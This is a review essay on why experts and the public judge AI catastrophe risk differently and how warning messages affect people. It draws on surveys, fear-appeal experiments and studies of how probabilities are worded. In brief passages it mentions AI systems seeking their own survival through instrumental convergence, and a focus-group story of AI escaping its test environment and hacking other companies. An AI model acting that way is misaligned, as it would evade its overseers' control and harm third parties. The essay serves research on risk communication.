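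Experts and the public judge the risk of AI catastrophe differently mainly because they disagree about what will happen. Different meanings of "risk" explain less of the gap. Fischhoff's early research suggested that laypeople give more weight to the potential for disaster, while experts judge risk by expected deaths. If that were the main difference over AI, the two groups would agree about what is likely to happen but disagree about how risky it is. Brauner and colleagues found nearly the reverse for extinction, where the groups' ratings were 1.4 points apart on likelihood but only 0.3 apart on risk. Both groups also rated misuse by criminals as riskier than the destruction of humanity, which makes sense only if both take probability into account.

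### What knowledge explains

Knowledge explains some specific differences. McClain and colleagues found that 62 per cent of experts expected AI to reduce truck-driving jobs, compared with 33 per cent of the public, presumably because experts follow self-driving vehicles more closely. German experts were also far more likely than the public to expect AI to favour certain groups of people, a fault that researchers have studied for years.

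It is less clear what kind of knowledge matters for judging catastrophic risk. Field asked participants how well they knew several ideas from safety research, including instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because these help with almost any goal. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of it or had only heard the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated, but the correlation was −0.23, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the variation in answers. Worry may also have led some people to the safety literature. Safety researchers knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning.

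Field randomly assigned participants to read one of four passages to test whether information would change their opinions. Three passages were warnings about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article about blocking the misuse of AI. Opinions hardly changed. However, only 87 people reached this part of the study, about 22 per passage, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and one short excerpt is not enough to teach anyone a subject.

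A longer exchange had a similar result. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute, describes a tournament in which AI specialists debated for months with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. At the end, the median specialist put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent, and the median superforecaster at 0.38 per cent. Both groups had read each other's arguments, so their estimates should have moved much closer together if ignorance of the arguments were the main cause of disagreement.

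Knowing more about AI does not consistently raise or lower concern about catastrophe. Researchers who publish at AI conferences know more about AI than the public and worry less about major harm, but experts who know the safety literature worry more than other experts. In Loakman and Lin's survey, 30 per cent of the public respondents worked in technology outside AI, and their answers did not differ significantly from everyone else's.

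### How good expert judgment is

Experts aren't necessarily right when they disagree with the public. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed nine studies in *Differences in Expert and Lay Judgments of Risk* (2001) and found little evidence that experts judge risk more accurately than the public, or even differently. The expert group that placed nuclear power twentieth had only 15 members, including a lawyer, a geographer and an economist, some of whom can't have known much about reactors. Later studies often compared mostly male experts with public samples that included more women, and men tend to rate hazards as less risky whatever their training.

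The Pew survey allows a rough check for this problem. Among its experts, 63 per cent of men and 36 per cent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If m is the share of men in the sample, then

63m + 36(1 − m) = 56,

which makes m about 0.74. With equal numbers of men and women, the experts' figure would have been about 50 per cent instead of 56. The public's was 17, so gender accounts for six or seven points of a 39-point gap. Age, education and income may account for more.

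Rowe and Wright showed that researchers had rarely tested expert judgment properly, not that experts judge badly. A proper test requires a known answer, and some forecasts about AI progress can now be checked against what happened. The 2022 tournament that Karger and colleagues describe also asked participants to predict how well AI would do on various tests. The AI specialists came closer than the superforecasters, but both groups underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects. Both also thought AI was unlikely to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by 2025, and the superforecasters gave this the lower probability. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

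This is evidence that knowledge of AI helps people predict AI, and that general forecasting skill does not make up for lacking it. But a few years of rapid progress are closer to one observation than to dozens, because anyone who simply expected fast progress would have scored well on nearly every question about AI. The result is also weak evidence about who is right on catastrophe, which depends on whether developers can control the systems and how governments respond, as well as on how capable the systems become.

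Experts' longer-range forecasts have varied between surveys and with the wording of the question. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Katja Grace and colleagues report that respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey gave even odds that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey in 2022 had put that date at 2060. When the 2023 survey asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the 2047 and 2116 dates should be close, and the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no settled view.

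The error in timing probably also affects the 5 per cent estimate of extinction. Researchers who expected human-level machines in the 2040s could assume there would be two decades to make them safe. If they now expect much less time, most of them have a reason to raise their estimates, unless something else has reassured them.

### Interests and the choice of career

Experts also have more to gain from AI. In Pew's survey, 76 per cent of them expected to benefit personally. Loakman and Lin point out that many jobs in the field are highly paid and practitioners may advance faster if companies can develop products quickly. They raise this possible conflict of interest when discussing training data, where 31 per cent of practitioners but only 4 per cent of the public thought companies should be free to use public material without the copyright holders' explicit consent.

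Pay is probably not the main reason for experts' optimism, because company employees are only a little more optimistic than academics. In the Pew data, 63 per cent of experts at private companies and 55 per cent of those at universities expected AI to be good for the country, so academics were still 38 points above the public. Employment made more difference to views of the companies. Sixty per cent of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of experts in business. Academics have interests too, though, because enthusiasm for AI brings them grants, students and job offers.

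Selection is harder to rule out. People who find a technology exciting are more likely to make it their career, so experts may have been optimistic before they gained any expertise. Safety research, in turn, attracts people who already think AI is dangerous. That could explain why safety researchers and industry professionals answered Field's questions so differently, even if neither group learned anything at work that changed its mind.

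A study could separate selection from learning by asking students about AI before they choose a specialism and again some years later. If those who go into AI were already more hopeful at the start, that would be evidence of selection, whereas if they became more hopeful afterwards, something about the job would be the cause. None of these surveys followed people over time. Selection seems likely to explain a good deal, because it can produce both the hopeful majority and the worried minority, which neither knowledge nor pay easily does alone.

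### Values and weights

People who agree on every fact can still disagree about AI if they care about different things. Brauner and colleagues measured one version of this, the weight that people give to risk compared with benefit. They fitted an equation for each group that predicts a person's overall opinion of AI from the risk and benefit that the person sees in it. On scales from −100 to 100, the equations are

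experts: opinion = −10.1 − 0.195 × risk + 0.623 × benefit

public: opinion = −3.6 − 0.361 × risk + 0.703 × benefit.

Experts like AI better than the public does because they see more benefit and less risk in it. Benefit counts about three times as much as risk for experts and about twice as much for the public, but this difference in weights has almost no effect on the average opinion. The public's average ratings were 34.7 for risk and −5.2 for benefit. The public's equation for predicting opinion from these ratings gives about −20, and so does the experts' equation. The experts' average ratings were 19.3 for risk and 15.3 for benefit, which give about −4 with their own equation.

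Experts' higher ratings of benefit account for most of the gap. Under the experts' equation, they contribute about 13 points, while experts' lower ratings of risk contribute about 3. This fits the Pew results, where the groups differed most over what AI will do for people. So a campaigner who assumes that experts are hopeful because they have overlooked the dangers may be arguing about the wrong thing. The weights would matter more for a prediction with high risk and no benefit, of which extinction is presumably the clearest example.

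### Cultural cognition

People may also form factual beliefs about risk that fit their group's values, a tendency called cultural cognition. The idea grew out of work by the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued in 1982 that people fear the dangers that threaten their preferred way of organising society.

The best-known evidence is about climate change. In *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks*, Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues (2012) asked 1,540 American adults how serious the risk was and tested their knowledge of science and skill with numbers. Concern fell very slightly as test scores rose, whereas it should have risen if people were unconcerned because they did not understand the science. Higher scorers were a little more concerned among people who favour equality and collective solutions,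 but less concerned among people who favour established authority and individual freedom, so the gap between the two groups was widest among the highest scorers.

Kahan argues that people benefit from agreeing with their group, because one person's opinion has no effect on the climate but can lose that person friends. On his account, clever people are better at finding reasons to agree. The survey also fits a less cynical explanation, in which each side trusts different sources and people who read more absorb more of what their sources say.

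Attempts to repeat this kind of finding have had mixed results. Caitlin Drummond and Baruch Fischhoff (2017) found that Americans with more education and scientific knowledge were more politically divided over climate change and human evolution, but found little such division over nanotechnology or genetically modified food. Kahan's group also reported an experiment in which people who were good with numbers misread a table about gun control more often when the correct answer went against their politics, but Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no link between numerical ability and this bias in a large sample of Americans. The survey pattern is fairly secure for issues that political parties already fight over, but the claim that cleverness makes people more biased is less certain.

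Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, applied Douglas and Wildavsky's theory to Pew's survey of the public. They sorted 5,255 adults by their pattern of answers and found four groups, which they named Extreme Alarm (29 per cent), Concerned Pragmatists (43), Moderate Skeptics (18) and AI Ambivalent (11). Groups that worried more about AI also rated local driving hazards, such as speeding, as more serious. The researchers interpret this as a sign of underlying worldviews. It might equally mean that some people worry about everything, or that some tend to choose the strongest answer on any scale.

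Cultural cognition can't easily explain why experts are more hopeful than the public. American academics lean left, so if liberals worry more about AI, politics should make university researchers more worried than average. Cultural cognition is more useful for explaining divisions within the public.

### Liberals, conservatives and the end of humanity

For a while, AI was not clearly a partisan issue. Earlier studies that Rafe and colleagues cite found conservatives somewhat more concerned about it than liberals. An early poll showed hardly any difference between the parties, and a commenter on *Don’t worry, there’s still time to polarize it*, an Effective Altruism Forum post about that poll, guessed that AI risk would eventually become a liberal issue.

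Concern about AI risk seems to be dividing along political lines. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent in 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 per cent. Even if each poll included only 300 liberals, chance alone would rarely produce a change of more than about eight points, so the 19-point rise is almost certainly real. In September 2026, YouGov also found that 53 per cent of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45 per cent of independents and 29 per cent of Republicans.

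Cultural cognition is a plausible explanation. In 2023 few people could have said what someone with their politics was supposed to think about AI. By 2026 this was easier to say, because President Trump had dismissed the warnings and opposed a slowdown. Liberals who distrust large corporations may also have come to see the danger as another harm done by powerful companies.

The theory does not fit the figures perfectly, though. If each side were adopting its group's position, conservatives should have become less worried as liberals became more worried, but conservatives' level of worry barely changed. Perhaps news about AI pushed everyone toward more worry, and political loyalty offset this among conservatives. A simpler possibility is that people worry more about a dangerous technology when they distrust the government in charge of it, and the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican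 between 2023 and 2026.

Two observations would help decide between these accounts. If cultural cognition explains the gap, it should be widest among the people who know most about AI, as it was for climate change. If the gap depends on who is president, it should shrink or reverse when a Democrat is next in office. Still, 44 per cent of conservatives worry that AI will end humanity. Republican politicians disagree about this in public, so conservative voters do not yet have a single party line.

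## What experiments show about warning messages

Researchers can test how a warning affects people by randomly assigning who receives it, so experiments can measure effects that polls about the warnings of September 2026 could not. Since the 1950s, psychologists have run such experiments on fear appeals, messages that try to change attitudes or behaviour by describing a threat. Most concern health. The few on AI are recent, and their results appear to conflict more than they do because they measure very different things.

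### How a fear appeal is supposed to work

One of the most widely used theories is the extended parallel process model, which the communication researcher Kim Witte published in 1992. According to Witte, people who receive a frightening message first assess the threat, which depends on how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). They lose interest if the threat seems small. Otherwise, they consider whether they can do what the message recommends (self-efficacy) and whether doing it would work (response efficacy).

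*The Role of Agency and Threat Immediacy*, a trial of messages about heavy drinking, describes the two possible responses to a warning. People who think they can avert the danger take the protective step, which is called "danger control". Those who think they can't avert it go into "fear control", managing their fear without addressing the danger. For example, a smoker might throw away a warning leaflet or decide that doctors exaggerate.

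Warnings about AI can easily describe a very large threat while giving people little reason to think they can reduce it. Jacob Coxon's resignation post is an example, and one commentator criticised it for leaving people unsure what to do. If Witte's model is right, such a warning could lead people to avoid the subject.

### Whether fear without efficacy backfires

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, people who saw a more frightening message ended up 0.29 standard deviations closer to its advice than people who saw a milder message or none. At that difference, a randomly chosen person from the first group would be closer to the advice than a randomly chosen person from the second about 58 per cent of the time, where 50 per cent would mean no effect.

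Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 in the 92 samples whose message assured people that they could act or that acting would work, and 0.21 in the 154 samples whose message did not. Such assurances therefore seem to help a good deal. But the effect was still positive without them, so fear alone does not generally make people avoid the subject. The study found no condition in which fear appeals reliably backfired.

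Results varied so much between studies, though, that the average is a poor predictor of the effect of any particular message. In a 2009 study by Wong and Cappella, a frightening message had no effect without efficacy information (−0.01) and a large one with it (0.81). In a 1987 study by Wurtele and Maddux, the message with no efficacy information had the largest effect (1.42).

*Threatening communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013), a stricter review, included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six that qualified, increasing the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high (an effect of 0.31). Tannenbaum and colleagues included many more studies, but they averaged attitudes, intentions and behaviour into one score, and their samples with and without efficacy information may have differed in other ways. Together, the two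 reviews suggest that fear without efficacy usually slightly changes what people think and may not change what they do.

The benefit of making a message more frightening also has limits. Tannenbaum and colleagues could compare highly frightening messages with moderately frightening ones in 21 samples, and the difference was −0.05, which is close to zero. The estimate is imprecise, but it doesn't support the idea that campaigners gain by making an already alarming message more frightening.

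Behaviour is the hardest outcome to change and the one researchers measure least. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear appeals affected attitudes more than intentions to get vaccinated. Only one of the 54 recorded whether people got the vaccine, and in that study the fear appeal made no difference.

### From personal health to a shared danger

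Only 13 of the 248 samples in Tannenbaum and colleagues' analysis concerned the environment or society. Their average effect was 0.24, with a confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.45, so fear appeals about shared dangers may work as well as those about health, or they may hardly work at all. A 1965 study by Powell, included in the analysis, found an effect of 0.84 for a threat to the listener's family and 0.01 for a threat to the nation. Each result comes from fewer than 30 people, so chance could easily have produced the difference.

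There is good reason to expect health and AI to differ. A smoker who quits lowers their own risk of cancer whatever other smokers do. Signing a petition for AI regulation is easy, so self-efficacy is high, but response efficacy is probably low because one signature hardly changes the danger.

The audiences and hazards differ too. More than half of the samples consisted of university students, and the average age was about 23. Most health messages also warn of hazards that nobody seriously disputes, whereas someone who finds an AI warning unpleasant can find an expert who rejects it. Fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended a one-time action (0.43) as when they recommended repeated action (0.21), which suggests they may work better for petitions than for a movement that needs people to take part for years.

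Some newer experiments tried to make shared dangers feel personal. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned Americans to write a story with an AI system about how a policy failure would affect their own lives, read an expert-written story on the same subject, or write with the system about something unrelated. One experiment, with 1,007 people, was about cuts to science funding, and another, with 894, was about a cyberattack on satellites.

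Compared with reading the expert's story, writing a personal story made the danger feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.38 in the other. Support for protective policies rose by 0.54 in the satellite experiment but by only 0.16 in the one on science funding, where the difference from unrelated writing (0.10) could have been chance. *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026) similarly reports that personalised letters about climate change raised American parents' emotional engagement but had limited other effects. A vivid story about life under uncontrolled AI might therefore make the danger feel close without changing what people want governments to do.

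### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often object that these warnings draw attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, call this objection the distraction hypothesis. They tested it with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain in three preregistered experiments, whose hypotheses and methods they published in advance.

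One group of participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the New York Times, so that the texts would differ between groups in content but not in style. Participants then rated what AI is capable of causing, how likely various outcomes are within ten years, and how significant each would be if it happened.

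The table shows how much higher or lower the ratings were among people who read the extinction headlines than in the control group. A dash means the experiment did not include that rating.

| Rating | February 2024 (3,000 people) | May 2024 (3,000) | June 2024 (4,800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI can cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
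| Immediate harms are likely (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Immediate harms would be significant (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, enough that a few would look true by chance. After they corrected for this, only the effects of +0.28, +0.25 and +0.18 were clearly different from zero. Extinction headlines therefore made people somewhat more inclined to believe that AI could cause a catastrophe. An increase of a quarter of a point on a five-point scale is modest, but a few headlines are also very little exposure.

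The −0.42 is the only sign of distraction in the table. It narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance and did not recur in the larger experiment a month later. If anything, extinction headlines made people slightly more inclined to believe in immediate harms too. This is fairly good evidence that hearing about extinction does not make people dismiss present problems.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the critics' main complaint. Survey respondents can rate every risk as serious, but newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. As with COVID-19 and climate change, people might stay just as worried about present harms while public attention moves elsewhere. To test that, researchers would have to study what editors publish and legislators debate. Hoes words the conclusion carefully in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming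 than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

The title of that statement also needs careful reading. Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely. But they rated the two about equally significant if they happened. It is odd that they rated the end of humanity no higher than job losses or misinformation. A ten-point scale may leave too little room for extinction, as the older risk questionnaires did, or people may give lower significance ratings to anything they find hard to believe.

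### Which messages people say would move them

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked which warnings would make people act. The lead author works for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns to get the public engaged in AI risk. In October 2025, the researchers tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each participant answered 15 questions. For each question, they saw four messages and picked the ones most and least likely to make them take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

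Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, those about inequality and mental health did worse, and those about existential risk came last. Among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk came fourth of six, although the paper's summary states that it did worst in all demographic groups.

Best-worst scaling forces people to choose among messages, so it ranks them well but cannot show whether any of them works. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best minus the number of times they chose it as worst. Even if all four messages shown would persuade someone to sign a petition, that person must call one of them the worst. A first-place ranking for jobs or a last-place ranking for existential risk therefore would not show whether that message persuades people. Giving participants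 a real petition to sign, and including a control group that saw no message, would have settled this.

Three messages are also a small sample of a theme. A single message about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality lowered the mental health average, and a badly written message about extinction could have done the same to its theme. AI-assisted weapons of mass destruction, also a catastrophic AI risk, came third, so the results do not show that catastrophe in general is a poor subject.

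Trippenbach and colleagues explain the failure of extinction messages partly by terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defensive, though they acknowledge having no direct experimental evidence of this for AI. Tannenbaum and colleagues had tested several of the theory's predictions about fear appeals and found no support for them. Messages that used the word "death" still had a positive effect on the same day (0.16) and more than two weeks later (0.35). Messages that didn't use it had somewhat larger effects (0.34 and 0.46), so mentioning death may weaken a message slightly, but it does not seem to make people reject the message altogether. Tens of thousands of people signed up to a campaign for an AI pause after the extinction warnings of September 2026, which also suggests that such warnings can mobilise people when they come from insiders and fill the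 news.

Trippenbach and colleagues themselves take the danger of extinction seriously. They hope that public anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to safety testing, independent audits and liability rules that would also reduce catastrophic risk, but concede that it might lead only to parental controls for chatbots. Whether it is honest to choose a theme because it mobilises people is a separate question. Their focus groups also give a reason to doubt the top-ranked theme, because participants who cared deeply about their jobs rarely connected the threat to politics and tended to see retraining as their own responsibility.

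A warning message can cover both present and future dangers. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, with separate groups of conservative and liberal men and women. The story that appealed to all of them began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved to AI systems that had escaped their test environment and hacked other companies, and ended with future catastrophes. Focus groups are too small to measure how well a message works, but the result is consistent with the idea that people find a catastrophe more credible when it follows from something they already recognise.

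### One evening at Harvard

People who hear a full argument might change their minds more than people who read headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes an evening event in March 2026 where Nate Soares argued for about 13 minutes that advanced AI threatens extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then spent about 35 minutes questioning Soares and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

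The average estimate of the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, while the median rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The median rose more because people chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 and 60–80 per cent, and the analysis used the middle of each range. The median of 89 answers is the 45th in order of size, so it jumped from 50 to 70 when a few people moved up a range. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down. Kestin and Soares had asked them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, so the 70 per cent is not a forecast of what will happen if governments step in.

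People new to the arguments changed their estimates most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments, 60 per cent raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. None of the 10 self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Ashkinaze and colleagues also found larger effects on people who knew little about the issue, so warnings may have the most effect on people who have not yet formed an opinion.

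The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and its median estimate beforehand was already ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023. These people may have been unusually open to the argument, or their estimates may have had little room to rise, so the result does not carry over to the general public. Forty people who filled in the survey before the talk also had no matching answers afterwards. If some of them left because they were unconvinced, the results from the remaining 89 overstate how persuasive the talk was.

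Without a control group, the survey also cannot show how much of the change came from the arguments. People may have given higher answers because they had spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they guessed what the organisers hoped for. Soares, whose talk the survey evaluated, co-wrote the paper. The paper calculates that the pattern of changes is thousands of times more likely if people tended to move up than if up and down were equally likely. That rules out chance but not these other explanations. A better test would randomly assign half of the audience to hear an equally skilled sceptic first. If that half moved down as much as the other half moved up, the result would mainly show that skilled speakers can sway an audience.

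There is some evidence that counterarguments matter. According to PulseAugur's AI-written summary, *AI Impacts survey finds arguments on AI risk sway public opinion slightly*, AI Impacts gave about 570 people arguments for AI risk. When the arguments came with counterarguments, more people lowered their estimate of existential risk than raised it. Without counterarguments, the average estimate rose by only 1.3 per cent. Estimates also depended on whether people typed a number, moved a slider or pressed a button.

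Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a longer written warning in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They gave 97 people a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from published articles about catastrophic risks and major harms from AI. Afterwards, readers viewed AI's effect on society more negatively and had less confidence in safety testing. The result for loss of human control, the subject closest to catastrophic risk, was inconclusive.

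The change in views of AI's effect on society is the more reliable of the two, because Hou and colleagues asked the same question before and after. For safety testing they used different questions each time, always in the same order, so people may have answered the later questions more gloomily whatever they had read. Hou and colleagues had also randomly assigned 718 other people to read neutral articles about AI. These people would have made a useful control group, but the researchers judged the packet's effect only by comparing its readers' answers before and after.

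### Persuasion and understanding

A message that changes beliefs may not lead to action. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 people in which AI chatbots tried to change participants' attitudes or get them to act, for example by signing real petitions or donating money. The chatbots had sizable effects on action, but these did not correlate with their effects on attitudes. Giving people information helped change their attitudes, but there was no evidence that it helped get them to act. So the warning that collects the most signatures may not be one that informs people or raises their estimate of extinction risk.

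Persuading people is different from helping them understand a warning. Researchers measure persuasion by how far people move towards the communicator's view. To measure understanding, they would have to test whether people can explain what the warning claims, what evidence supports it, how uncertain it is and why some experts reject it. Suppose that after a moving speech, one listener raises their estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe from 5 to 30 per cent but cannot say how AI would cause it. Another listener, who understood the speech better, lowers their estimate from 5 to 3 per cent and can state both the argument and the step they doubt.

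The second listener is the success by the National Research Council's standard. A warning can even persuade people by confusing them. For example, someone who thought Evan Hubinger's estimate referred to today's chatbots would probably be more frightened than someone who knew it didn't.

None of these AI studies tested understanding in this sense. The Harvard audience, especially newcomers, became more confident in its estimates, and Kestin and Soares suggest that this reflects greater clarity. But people can also grow more confident after hearing a persuasive speaker whose argument they could not repeat. Hou and colleagues used a reading test only to exclude participants who had not read the articles carefully. A researcher could test understanding fairly easily by asking people, before and after a warning, to give the best argument on each side, and comparing their answers with those of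 a control group.

The table shows what four of the AI studies measured. Hoes and Gilardi collected data on feelings, policies and petitions, but in their article they analyse only beliefs about what AI can do, how likely the outcomes are and how much they would matter.

| Study | Belief | Worry | Understanding | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | yes | feelings towards AI | no | yes | signing a petition |
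| Trippenbach and colleagues | no | no | no | no | only what people said would move them |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | yes | no | no, only confidence | whether AI risk should be a global priority | no |
| Hou and colleagues | yes | no | only a reading test | no | no |

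## Preparing a message and stating a disputed probability

Fischhoff and colleagues developed the mental models approach at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1990s as a way of writing messages that help people understand a danger. A mental model is a person's picture of how something works, such as how a gas gets into a house and how to get it out. Morgan, Fischhoff and colleagues set out the approach in *Risk Communication* (2002). Their basic rule is that a message should concentrate on what people need to know but don't already know. They observed that risk messages break this rule remarkably often.

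### From an expert map to a tested draft

Preparing a message starts with a decision the audience faces, such as whether to test a house for radon. Communicators ask experts what affects the outcome and draw the answers as an influence diagram, in which an arrow joins two factors if knowing one should change a prediction about the other. A diagram for AI might have an arrow from competition between companies to the time they spend on safety testing, and another from testing to the chance that someone finds a dangerous flaw before release. Experts who disagree about the probability of catastrophe could still agree on many arrows. They would have to mark others as disputed, such as an arrow from how capable a system is to how hard it is to switch off.

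The next step is open-ended interviews, in which people describe the hazard in their own words. *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, which Fischhoff co-wrote for *Issues in Science and Technology*, describes people who assumed that radon would contaminate a house for years, like the chemicals at a toxic waste site. Radon is in fact easy to deal with, but someone who believes otherwise has little reason to buy a test. Experts can also learn from the interviews. When farmers in Kenya rejected a chemical dip that disinfects poultry, the experts hadn't realised that shoppers were afraid of the chemical.

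Interviews can reveal which beliefs people hold, but they give only a rough estimate of how common each belief is. If 10 per cent of the public hold a belief, the chance that at least one of 25 interviewees holds it is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93 per cent. But if five of the 25 mention a belief, the share of the public who hold it could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 39 per cent. The third step is therefore to give a larger sample a questionnaire that measures how common each belief is.

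The communicators then draft a message about the gaps that affect the decision. Many people may be wrong about how a chatbot produces sentences, but that matters less to a voter than a mistake about who could cause a disaster. People from the intended audience read the draft and say what they are thinking as they read. Their comments show where they misread it or looked for something that wasn't there. The communicators then revise the draft and test it again.

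The FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how to communicate about social issues, did some of this for AI. *Communicating About the Social Implications of AI* (Conklin, L'Hôte and colleagues, 2021) describes 11 interviews with researchers and advocates, followed by two-hour interviews with 25 members of the public. People used "AI" for almost any impressive new device, including fitness trackers. They often thought of AI's predictions as a way of seeing the future and tended to assume that AI does harm only when somebody intends it to.

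That last belief matters most for warnings about catastrophe. A company could lose control of an AI system even if everyone who works there means well. Someone who thinks harm requires bad intent may hear the warning as an accusation against the developers, and dismiss it because the developers seem decent. The interviewees also assumed that AI would inevitably keep improving, and some thought it would inevitably replace people. Conklin and colleagues advise communicators to explain how a solution would work, so that people don't become fatalistic.

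The study is only a starting point, because it concerned algorithms in policing, child welfare and health care and came out before ChatGPT. People's ideas about AI have probably changed a great deal since then. The focus groups of summer 2026 are more recent, but they tested people's reactions to prepared stories, not what people believed before hearing them. A company or campaign group that wants to warn the public about losing control of AI should do new interviews, and 50 hours of conversation is not much for an organisation of that size. A researcher who is about to resign cannot do all this, but could ask a few strangers to read the post aloud and explain it.

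### Words such as "likely"

Many experts prefer words to numbers when they describe a probability. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate science for governments, officially defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" as at least 90 per cent. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, asked people to put numbers on the words in sentences from the panel's 2007 report. Their answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among people who had the definitions in front of them.

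*The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) was a larger study, covering 24 countries and 17 languages. Participants read a sentence saying that heatwaves were "very likely" to become more frequent, and Fordham University reports that the vast majority took this to mean around 70 per cent. Printing the number beside the word helped considerably, and for the most extreme words it doubled the share of people who understood them as the IPCC intended. Another remedy is to base the definitions on how people already use the words. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2017) found that people understood such scales better than the official ones.

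Official terms for probability would work especially badly for AI risk. On the IPCC's scale, a chance between 10 and 33 per cent is "unlikely". American intelligence agencies use a standard, tested on 924 people in *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), that calls anything from 5 to 20 per cent "very unlikely". A communicator who followed either scale could make a one-in-eight chance of extinction sound safe to ignore.

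The seriousness of a danger can also lead people to call a low probability "likely". *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale* (2025) reports that 10 of 19 professional forecasters took "likely" to mean 50 per cent or less, and one took it to mean that 8 slopes in 100 would avalanche. Some of them may consider even a 10 per cent chance of triggering an avalanche high. Someone could likewise honestly call a 10 per cent chance of human extinction from AI "likely", while an intelligence analyst could call the same chance "very unlikely".

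Other phrases have no agreed meaning. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, was the source of the "meaningful risk" of losing control that Chivers reported, and a reader could take that phrase to mean 2 per cent or 40 per cent. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI was more open about not having a number, admitting in a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) to not knowing "what my probabilities are on literal extinction" but calling the pace of development "frankly terrifying".

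In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, Gold (2026), an engineer who builds AI infrastructure, would like insiders to follow that example. Gold argues that a probability from a senior researcher implies both expertise and evidence. No field has a record of predicting AI extinction, and the figures come mostly from judgment. Gold does not object to warning people or explaining how things could go wrong.

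Gold is right about how people hear such numbers, but someone who calls the risk "serious" or "negligible" still has at least a rough probability in mind. A legislator deciding how much delay is worth accepting needs to know whether "serious" means 0.1 per cent or 30 per cent. It seems better to give the number and make clear that it is a personal judgment. People who have no number they would stand by should say so, as Wolfe did.

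### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

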